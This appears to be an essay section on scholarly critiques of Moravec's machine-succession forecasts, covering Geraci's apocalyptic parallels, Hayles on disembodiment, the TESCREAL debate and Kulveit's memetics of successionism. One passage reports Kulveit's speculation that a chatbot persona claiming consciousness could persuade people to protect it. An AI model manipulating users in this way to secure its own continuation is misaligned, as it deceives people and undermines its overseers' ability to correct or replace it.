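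In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued that popular science books, chiefly those of Moravec and Kurzweil, share three elements with early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly one, and new bodies to live in there. He expanded the argument into a book of the same name in 2010. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson 2019) compares the two-stage history in some Christian versions of apocalypticism with the one in the books about robots.

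| Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Good people suffer in a world full of evil | Minds suffer in bodies that learn slowly and die |
| God has decided the outcome | Evolution and computing trends make it inevitable |
| The saved receive glorified bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| God raises the dead | Future minds simulate the dead |
| Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years | Technology creates a paradise on Earth |
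| The Earth ends and a New Jerusalem replaces it | Machines overthrow biological life and spread through the universe |

Some of these matches are loose, because a person who emigrates may also dislike home, expect a better country and hope to become someone new there. The last two rows are more striking because they list Moravec's welfare and expansion paths in the right order. But he had an economic reason for that order, since he expected untaxed companies in space to outgrow the taxed ones on Earth.

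Unlike God in Revelation, who judges people and punishes the wicked, Moravec's machines don't sort people by how they have lived. Moravec also allowed that his forecast might be wrong, while believers in an apocalypse are sure of the outcome.

Moravec saw part of the resemblance himself. He told Platt that he had grown up Catholic, rebelled as a teenager, and later had bitter theological debates with his wife, a biblical scholar. By 1995 he was a little less firm in his atheism, and he said his ideas about resurrection were in some ways "not so different from those of early theologians". This doesn't show that he got them from the Church, since his pattern theory of identity leads to the same ideas without theology. Kurzweil went further in an interview for the Associated Press. According to *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025), he eventually said yes when the reporter asked whether he considered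 AI his religion.

Geraci also tried to find out how far these ideas had spread. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he reports that many people at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. In a survey he promoted on robots.net and elsewhere, 30 percent of robot enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. People who liked the subject were probably more likely to answer, and those who had read a book did not necessarily believe it. Geraci says that most Western robotics research doesn't depend on these promises.

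Geraci found more influence in politics and business. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology programme, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal spending on the field. Kurzweil's own contribution is hard to judge because Congress heard from many other people. Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded on a NASA site with money from Google, received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate course.

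Japan is Geraci's main evidence that a different religious background can lead to different expectations. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for the first robots installed in factories. Geraci connects this tradition with Japan's readiness to welcome robots into public life. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways, such as its shortage of workers, so one comparison can't show how much religion matters. Ali argues in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* that Geraci overlooks how religion and race are connected. Geraci and Robinson published this critique in their symposium and praised it.

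### Minds without bodies

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who had also trained as a chemist, was so disturbed by *Mind Children* that she spent six years on a response, according to the review *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*. Hayles opens *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with the Turing test, placing the reader alone in a room, exchanging messages with two unseen correspondents through computer terminals. She then turns to Moravec's robot surgeon. She objects that both set-ups exclude the body from the start, because they already treat a mind as something that can pass through a wire.

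Hayles traces the mistake to the engineer Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures how much uncertainty a message removes. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, however it is sent and whatever depends on it. A telephone company can safely ignore the medium and the meaning. In Metanexus' *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, Hayles argues that others took this idea far beyond its original context, and that Moravec's uploading depends on it. She also admits that transhumanism keeps drawing her back, and compares it to "an obsessive and very neurotic lover".

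Hayles also describes the view of the body that makes uploading seem natural. In a passage reproduced in *Posthumanity*, she writes that this view treats the body as "the original prosthesis", a tool each of us learns to operate, so replacing it with a machine continues a process that began before birth. Weiss, in *Posthuman Pleasures*, reports Hayles's argument that this view revives the worst features of an older liberal idea of the self, in which a person is a mind that owns a body.

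Moravec gave uploaded people simulated bodies, though, and thought that anyone who abandoned the body and the ways of thinking that come with it would stop being human. He and Hayles agree that the body matters a great deal to being human, but disagree about whether a simulated one would be enough. Settling that would take evidence about what the mind gets from living tissue that a good simulation would lack, which the history of Shannon's theory doesn't provide.

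In *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, Lorrimar looks for such evidence in research on metaphor, which suggests that people think through their bodily experience. We speak of grasping an argument or warming to a neighbour, for example. Language models now use these expressions fluently without hands or skin, so a speaker evidently doesn't need a body to use them well, although the models learned them from people who had bodies.

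Hayles's objection also leaves most of Moravec's forecast untouched, because only uploading depends on copying a human mind.

### One ideology or several

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put Moravec's successors in a much larger group, which they called TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning, effective altruism tries to do the most good with the money available, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres traced this "bundle" to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that it drives the race to build human-level AI.

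These movements are historically linked, since several writers moved between them and the readers of *Extropy* knew each other's work. The comparison with eugenics is harder to judge. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) writes that the old eugenicists wanted certain human groups to dominate, while transhumanists such as the investor Peter Thiel apparently want a new species to take over. When an interviewer asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for some time before saying yes. He also said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program.

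Twentieth-century eugenicists had people sterilised against their will. The comparison with eugenics is therefore strongest when futurists ignore people who refuse, as Moravec did when he said they would "get used to it", and weakest when someone only wants to alter their own body.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects to the word "successionism", which journalists have adopted. Successionists want to build separate AIs that take our place, but many of their opponents in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. In Torres's view, both groups expect posthumans to replace biological humanity and disagree mainly about who the posthumans will be. Torres calls both "pro-extinctionist" and thinks the narrower word hides the second group.

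Torres is right about Moravec, who welcomed both kinds of successor and expected competition to make them alike.

Others hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, in which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans live on beside them. Torres finds this totally implausible because humans would be useless to the posthumans and use up resources they wanted. Torres's expectation is close to Moravec's forecast for the Earth, though Torres is appalled by the prospect. One possible answer to Torres is Hanson's argument that machines might respect human property to protect their own.

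Even if Torres's forecast is correct, people who favour posthumans don't necessarily favour extinction. A minister who approves a motorway can expect deaths on it without wanting anyone to die. Torres quotes Amodei's statement that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but notes that Amodei also mentions risks and would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. The quotation shows Amodei's interest in posthumans, but Torres infers where that interest leads.

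*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), a second October article, discusses a recent post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". This sounds more like approval than his earlier uses of the metaphor, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it as readiness to replace humans. But Musk doesn't say in that sentence what would happen to the humans. Torres also counts the blogger Scott Alexander as a pro-extinctionist. Alexander had written that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Since he gives an early grave as a reason against a ban, he presumably wants people to go on living.

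Some of the people labelled TESCREAL reject the acronym. The transhumanist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that it works like a conspiracy theory and lumps together people with very different politics. Many effective altruists, for instance, have spent years trying to prevent the extinction that a successionist would accept. The investor Marc Andreessen, by contrast, adopted the label. The term is useful for tracing who influenced whom, but it doesn't reliably show what any one person wants.

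### Why the idea might comfort AI developers

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) examines why successionism spreads and sets aside whether it is true. Its author, Jan Kulveit, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. He begins with a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. Contradictory beliefs also produce errors, which people feel as discomfort, so an idea that removes the contradiction can spread whether or not it is true.

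An engineer might believe that she is a good person, that AI may destroy humanity, and that her job is to speed it up. She could resign, decide that the risk is small, or decide that it is better for responsible people to build it first. Successionism gives her another option, which is to see the machines as worthy heirs and herself as a hero. Kulveit adds four more sources of discomfort: sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe, fear of ending up on the wrong side of history, and the habit of assuming that progress is good.

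He expects new ideologies to draw mostly on older ideas and attitudes, including contempt for humanity, appeals not to discriminate against machines, claims that the outcome is inevitable, Moravec's "mind children", and a taste for power that he compares with Italian Futurism. AIs may spread such ideas too, since a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious can persuade people to protect it, although AI companies have reasons to train their models to deny being conscious.

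Kulveit's theory better explains why developers might adopt Moravec's ideas today than why Moravec had them. Moravec was building toy robots at the age of ten, and he had little guilt to relieve when he published his forecast, because few of his colleagues then worried that AI would kill anyone.

The theory predicts that the discomfort will be strongest among people close to advanced AI, but successionists could also be concentrated there because people who already held the view were more likely to enter the field. If 1 percent of people welcomed machine heirs and were five times as likely as everyone else to work in AI, about 5 percent of AI workers would be successionists even if none had adopted the view for comfort. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people about their views before and after they joined the industry.

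The opposing belief, that AI will probably kill everyone, can be explained in a similar way. It can make a person feel like one of the few who understand what is going on, and it may also be a relief to think that failure won't be one's own fault. Kulveit calls successionism "both false and dangerous", but his account of how it spreads doesn't show that it is false. He argues that separately in an appendix. One of his arguments there is that successionists defend the modest claim that some handover might someday be good, then proceed as if they had shown that the likely ones would be good.

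### Origins and evidence

Noble's book describes Isaac Newton as seeing himself as a prophet uncovering the mind of God. This may explain why he worked so hard, but it has no bearing on whether his laws of motion are correct. Likewise, whether the machine succession scenarios are correct does not depend on whether they came from Christianity, Shannon's theory, eugenics or an uneasy conscience.

In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci says that the religious parallels make transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies less likely, because no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. He grants that measurements of technical progress are better evidence than a religious vision. He also thought that Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, and doubted that work such as Google's suggested email replies would lead to godlike machines. Since then, programs that grew out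 of similar research on predicting text have begun to prove conjectures that had long been open. This greatly changes the evidence about machine intelligence without affecting the parallel with Revelation.

A forecaster's hopes are a good reason to check any numbers he was free to choose, such as the multiplier Moravec used to get from the retina to the whole brain. But the only way to tell which of his forecasts were good is to compare them with what happened, and his religious background has no bearing on that comparison.
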